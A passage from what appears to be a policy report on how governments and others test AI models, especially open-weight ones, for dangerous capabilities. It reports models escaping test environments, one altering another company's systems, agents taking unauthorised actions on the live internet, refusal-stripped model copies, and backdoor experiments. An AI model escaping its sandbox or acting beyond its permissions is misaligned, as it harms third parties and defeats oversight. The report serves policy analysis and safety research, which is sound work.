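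New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue and computing limits. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers reports that fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, which will be annual from 2028.

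A start-up with an 8-billion-parameter model is far below these limits, since it would have to train the model on about two quadrillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. California's law also doesn't cover someone who only fine-tunes another company's frontier model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computation.

California's law could apply to a Qwen model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because Alibaba's revenue is well above the law's threshold, but the state might struggle to enforce it against a company in China. An independent Chinese developer with revenue below the threshold would have fewer duties, even if it trained a model with as much compute.

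Congress might still override some of these laws. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily block certain state AI laws. New York has nevertheless opened registration for the developers its law covers.

### Programmes that reach other models

China regulates generative AI mainly by the service offered, not by the size of the model. Its 2023 Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whether the model is open or closed. They weren't written to cover posting weights on an American website without offering such a service. Özcan and colleagues say the Measures concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and pay less attention to the particular risks of advanced models.

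Even so, China has probably required tests of more models than any other government. Companies must register public chatbots with the regulator, which had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Under the technical requirements, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of ordinary questions that it should answer. Many of the questions concern political content, though, so a pass is little evidence about whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

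South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the American state laws in that it applies its safety duties only to very large models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The UK had no rules aimed at open-weight models when Özcan and colleagues reviewed the subject in mid-2025. AISI tests such models as part of its research programme and chooses which ones to download.

Singapore has done more to test ordinary models in ordinary use. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority organised a red-teaming challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models. These were Claude and three models with open weights: Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages.

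Singapore also led a joint exercise in 2025 in which government institutes, including those of Japan, South Korea and the UK, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. Gemma 2 27B counts as a small model, so the exercise shows that governments can test such models together and in languages other than English. But both exercises were one-off projects on a handful of models. Nobody was required to submit a model, and neither exercise created a list of models for governments to keep testing.

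### Four hypothetical models

Applying the schemes to the same models makes their differences easier to see. The first is a closed frontier model with leading hacking ability, from an American company that signed the Accord, has revenue above $500 million and used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model. The second is a large open-weight model that a Chinese start-up with lower revenue trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and released under a permissive licence.

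The small model has 8 billion parameters and took 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train. A European start-up published the model's weights under a permissive licence. The derivative is a copy of the Chinese model. An anonymous user removed the copy's refusals, which took almost no computation, and then uploaded it.

The choice of threshold matters a lot for the Chinese model. Its developer has full systemic-risk duties in the EU but none under the American schemes. The model would have been below the EU's threshold too if its developer had needed less than half as much computation. The derivative is at least as easy to misuse as the original model, but nothing in the table requires its uploader to test it. To enforce such a requirement, authorities would first have to find the uploader.

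| Scheme | Closed frontier model | Large open-weight model from abroad | Start-up's 8-billion-parameter model | Anonymous derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework (voluntary) | Up to 30 days of government access | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Developer hasn't signed | Developer hasn't signed | Uploader hasn't signed |
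| EU AI Act | Evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports | Same duties, with no open-source exemption | Copyright policy and training-data summary | No duties for the uploader |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Safety framework and incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Below the limits | Below the limits | Below the limits |
| China's Interim Measures | Only if a company offers it to the public in China | Registration and tests for the developer's public chatbot in China | Only if a company offers it to the public in China | Only if a company offers it to the public in China |
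| Testing by AISI or CAISSI on their own initiative | Needs the developer's help for full access | Possible without permission, and likely if it leads its class | Possible without permission, but unlikely | Possible without permission, but unlikely |

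## Arguments and proposals for wider coverage

The US government's decision to leave open-weight models out of its testing framework drew criticism within days. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that a company should have to reduce a model's risks whether or not it publishes the weights, a choice he calls a "separate business decision". Others think testing more models would waste scarce expertise or burden the small developers who depend on open models.

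### Why open-weight models might need the same tests

MacCarthy argues that if the risks of closed models justify government testing, they also justify testing open models, which can go wrong in the same ways. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because the testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured the test, and the model then altered another company's internal systems. The open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped a test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting it from the tests its predecessor would face.

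Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning or distilling it. This answer is weak because a company can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job or close an account, while someone who has the weights needs no permission. A better answer is that testers can themselves remove the model's refusals and measure what it can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

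Developers also can't take back published weights, which makes a test before release more valuable. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to either of two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have made little difference to anyone who had already downloaded them. The argument for testing before release is strongest for models that can do something new, since releasing other models adds little risk.

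Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. In June he called for outside testers and for governments to have the power to block models that fail, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. He thinks open-weight models may carry more risk but would judge them by their test results. In its 2024 report, NTIA had already recommended that the federal government set criteria for which dual-use models need testing before developers publish the weights.

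Another argument is aimed at supporters of open models. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) predict that if a dangerous open model appears and civilian agencies have no established way to assess it, security agencies will easily persuade political leaders to restrict open models, perhaps on the basis of secret tests. They want CAISI to hire more staff and build tests for open models now, including tests that assume users will remove the safeguards. The White House has so far taken the opposite approach, but its sudden order against Mythos and Fable shows how quickly its policy can change.

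These proposals would still leave out most of the models on Hugging Face. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry mainly about highly advanced ones. The case for testing small models and altered copies depends much more on everyday harms, such as wrong medical advice in Hausa, which get little attention in this debate.

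### Why testers might concentrate on the frontier

The main argument for concentrating on frontier models is that there aren't enough testers. Few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and testing weak models leaves them less time for strong ones. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who want more testing, concede that neither the government nor outside testing organisations can yet evaluate models on a large scale before release.

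A legal duty to test more models could reduce scrutiny of the most dangerous ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release but let developers release them anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. For example, if CAISI could finish 20 reviews a year, it could review four models from each of five frontier companies. If the law then added 20 open-weight models without funding more staff, half of the 40 models would be released unreviewed, possibly including the most capable.

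This is a good reason not to give every model the same test, but a much weaker reason to skip inexpensive initial screening.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that the risks of models behind the frontier are "increasingly well understood", while a frontier model may bring unfamiliar ones. This is probably right about general capability, because testers have had months to study closed models of similar strength. The argument is less convincing for a particular copy of a model. Someone could know what Llama-3.2-1B can do without knowing that one four-bit version of it had lost most of its refusals.

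The same article claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. That is out of date for cyberattacks, now that GLM-5.3 has come close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. But the article mainly opposes restrictions on open models, and it accepts a fair amount of testing. It would support, if necessary, requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with CAISI or AISI, and record why they decided to go ahead.

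### Objections to new burdens on open models

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and about two dozen other companies and groups published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Hugging Face. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many researchers find and fix problems. They also say defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose prohibition and "premature restrictions".

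Amodei agrees about costs and competition but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The balance depends on the kind of attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after closed models refused to help, but in biology, an attacker might use a model to make a virus quickly from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

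The letter mostly argues against bans, but its signatories praise rigorous testing and want public investment in evaluation frameworks. *How to Beat China and Make AI Safe*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, points out that they never say which weights are safe to release. They could support extensive testing and still oppose every restriction that might follow from a bad result.

Start-ups made a similar case against a ban two days earlier. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that losing access to foreign models would raise their costs and help established firms. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Those founders could also lose a lot if a model they rely on turns out to be unsafe.

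Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, objects to regulation in general and said in August that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). He is right that a fixed list of dangerous abilities would become outdated, but a law can require testing and let an agency update the tests and thresholds. LawAI, a legal research group, expects thresholds to need regular updates and notes that governments manage to set imperfect cut-offs in every other field.

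In October Cairncross made what may be a better argument, that once a government enters a field directly, it tends to want to "adjust the dials", and this is hard to reverse (reported in Starks (2026), *National cyber director*). A testing duty for a few models could gradually become a licensing requirement for many. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by giving the duty an expiry date or requiring a new vote to extend it to smaller models.

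David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He told critics that models would have to wait for approval while China faced no such delay, according to Fortune (2026). R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly argues that when the US makes its own models harder to get, users switch to others, such as GLM-5.2. If the US tested every model offered on its market, as MacCarthy proposes, Chinese developers would have an advantage only in other countries.

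The cost of expensive tests is a good reason to exempt small developers from them or have the public pay. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Position* that a frontier company could train and publish an extra model with 8 billion parameters for about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of what it spends on training a frontier model. At an assumed price of $15,000, a deep test would add 16% to the cost of the small model but less than 0.02% to that of the frontier model. A start-up would probably pay more than $93,000 to produce the small model because it couldn't reuse a frontier company's data and software, but the test would still be a much bigger burden for it than for a frontier company. A $50 screening would add only about 0.05% to the small model's cost.

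### Who gains from each position

Closed-model companies would benefit from more scrutiny of open models (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Sacks has warned of regulatory capture, where large companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks Anthropic's proposal is defensible in principle but notes that Anthropic is well capitalised. Amodei denies wanting to protect Anthropic from competition and says he has "never advocated" a ban on open weights (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

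Anthropic has backed rules that would bind it too, including a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the results. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. OpenAI has also warned policymakers about powerful open models, but it signed the industry letter and publishes its own open models.

The letter's other signatories also have plenty to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and cloud companies rent out those chips. The chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir have argued that customers can control their AI costs by running open models in their own data centres, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. Companies that sell evaluations would profit from mandatory testing. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims,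 but they don't show which side is right.

### Who could do the testing

A public institute can download and test any model whose weights are published, including one from a foreign company or an anonymous uploader. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that this has a diplomatic benefit, because American and Chinese researchers can examine the same weights without having to trust each other's reports. Özcan and colleagues want the government institutes to set risk thresholds and document their methods. They also want the EU AI Office's planned network of evaluators to cover open-weight models, so that they get at least as much scrutiny as equally capable closed models.

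A publicly funded institute doesn't have to please the developers it tests, but it does depend on politicians. CAISSI's small budget and its silence since the summer show how much that dependence matters. Secrecy makes political pressure harder to detect. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* that an opaque process could let an administration use security as a pretext for blocking a model it disliked. The rules, thresholds and most results can be public even though the test questions have to stay private. The American framework itself was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, in *The Many Open Questions*).

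Private assessors could add capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the framework it examined would need a new industry of private assessors, and that a government assessment could be faster and more independent when there are only about five frontier companies to cover. Private firms would be more useful if there were hundreds of models to test. But an assessor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead collect a fee from developers and assign the assessors itself.

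These assessors would also need accreditation. The accrediting body could evaluate applicants as one would evaluate a screening test, by measuring how many known dangerous models they identify. It should check their security just as carefully, because Irregular's mistake let Muse Spark 1.1 reach a real company. Government testers need the same checks. Nextgov reports that agents in AISI's tests took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

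In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for researchers who test models without a developer's invitation, similar to the protection that software security researchers have (Stanford HAI). This protection matters most for closed models, since a developer can't cut off a tester who already has the weights.

Hosting platforms could test models when people upload them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act. Hugging Face already uses a scanner called Guardian, which has found security vulnerabilities in thousands of models. Guardian looks for threats such as backdoors and files that could attack the user's computer, so a clean scan doesn't show whether a model would help with a crime.

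Platforms can also search for warning signs. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* counted more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face under "abliterated", but uploaders could choose another word if the site banned that one. Hosts want people to upload and download models, so an outside body should set the tests and check a sample of the results.

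A shared public test server would help small developers most. A developer would submit a model and get back a score without seeing the questions, and wouldn't have to write a test or hire experts. The server would need to limit the number of attempts, because a developer could otherwise submit many versions of a model and publish only the best score. If chance moves each score by about 3.5 points, the best of 20 equally good versions would score about 6.5 points too high on average.

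Governments could also offer developers something in return for being tested. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute memo, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose such a trade. The leading American companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. To get it, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. Models would then be tested before release, when a bad result is most useful. But the schedule would put pressure on evaluators to pass models close to their release dates, so the deal would have to allow delays without penalty.

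In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes a financial incentive. The government would commit in advance to pay American developers for open-weight models that met set criteria for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. One thousandth of a $10 billion commitment would double CAISI's budget for a year. The agency that wants the models shouldn't also decide whether they meet the criteria.

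| | Public institute | Private assessors | Hosting platforms | Shared test server | Release deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Free of developers, exposed to politics | Weak if developers choose and pay | Weak without outside checks | Good if a public body runs it | Schedules and payments add pressure to pass |
| Funding | Taxes | Developers' fees | Platforms' revenue | Taxes or industry contributions | Legal protection or public money |
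| Foreign or anonymous developers | Any published weights | Only those that need a regulated market | Anyone who uses the platform | Mostly volunteers | Only those that want the reward |
| Speed | After release, unless developers give early access | Before release, if the law requires it | At upload | Quick for short tests | Before release |
| Secrecy of questions | Strong | Weaker as more firms hold them | Weak if every platform needs a copy | Good with limited attempts | Depends on the evaluator |
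| After a bad result | Can warn the public | Can withhold approval | Can label or remove the listing | Developer decides | Weights stay private |

Özcan and colleagues suggest that people outside the company could still use a model that fails an evaluation. The company could give the weights only to approved researchers, as UK Biobank does with its medical data, or let people work with the model in a secure environment without downloading it.

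### Small "analog" models for public study

Upadhyay and colleagues propose requiring frontier companies to publish small models that outsiders could study in place of the closed ones. Within one to three months of deploying a frontier model, a company would have to release an "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (5 to 50 billion for a trillion-parameter model). It would train the analog on the same data and objectives as the original, then distil the original into it. Companies that refused could face fines or a temporary ban on new releases.

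The $93,000 estimate is for an analog with 8 billion parameters. It consists of about $70,000 for initial training, $12,000 for distillation, $9,000 for safety training and $2,000 for three years of hosting.

The proposal depends on whether a safety method that works on the analog also works on the original. In one of the main experiments, researchers gave models a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes them misbehave. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, they suppressed the bad behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activations. After they translated the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. A second group transferred vectors for changing other behaviours from a 1-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one.

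In these experiments, the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, but a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only in very large models. All four work for the AI company Martian, and one of them, Narmeen Oozeer, also led the backdoor experiment. Independent tests across a much larger gap in size would therefore be valuable.

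Analogs could help researchers develop safety methods, but even if the methods transfer well, analogs can't replace tests of the frontier models. Small models store fewer facts and do much worse on long practical tasks, so a harmless analog would be weak evidence that a frontier model couldn't break into a network. The analog would also arrive after the frontier model was already in use. Analogs would add to the supply of capable small models, and would need testing themselves.

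### What can follow a bad result

Once people have downloaded a dangerous model, the remaining options depend partly on its size. MacCarthy would ban models that fail and enforce the ban through platforms like Hugging Face and cloud companies like Amazon. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that such a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, since others could share the weights within minutes. Semafor also calls enforcement futile.

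A ban would work better against very large models than small ones. Kimi K3's weights fill at least 20 high-end chips, so most criminals would have to rent the hardware, and cloud companies could refuse to serve them. Criminals might still find a host abroad, which is why MacCarthy also wants cooperation with China. A ban would do almost nothing about Qwen3.8-27B, which a person can store on a memory stick and run on a gaming computer.

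For some dangers, a bad test result is useful mainly as a warning. After Anthropic announced Mythos, companies such as Mozilla used a private version to find and fix flaws in their software, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start may have been enough. Biological defences take far longer. Governments might need to screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment, and would have to start long before an open model became dangerous. Testing closed frontier models can give them some of that time.

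Everyday harms are easier to deal with after release. If a model gives dangerous advice about tuberculosis in Hausa, a platform can put a warning on the model's page, the developer can publish a better version, and clinics can switch to it. Some people will keep using the old copy, but most have no reason to prefer it.

Any of these measures could also be wrongly applied to a harmless model. The Brennan Center asks who would have the final say if government testers and a developer disagreed about how serious a flaw was, and the American process had no published standard or appeal when the Hindustan Times article appeared. In the cheaper of the two screening schemes costed earlier, 40 of the 56 models that the first test flagged were harmless, so a platform that removed all 56 would mostly punish innocent developers. The platform could instead add a temporary warning, and remove a model only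 after a deep test confirmed the problem and the uploader had a chance to challenge the result.
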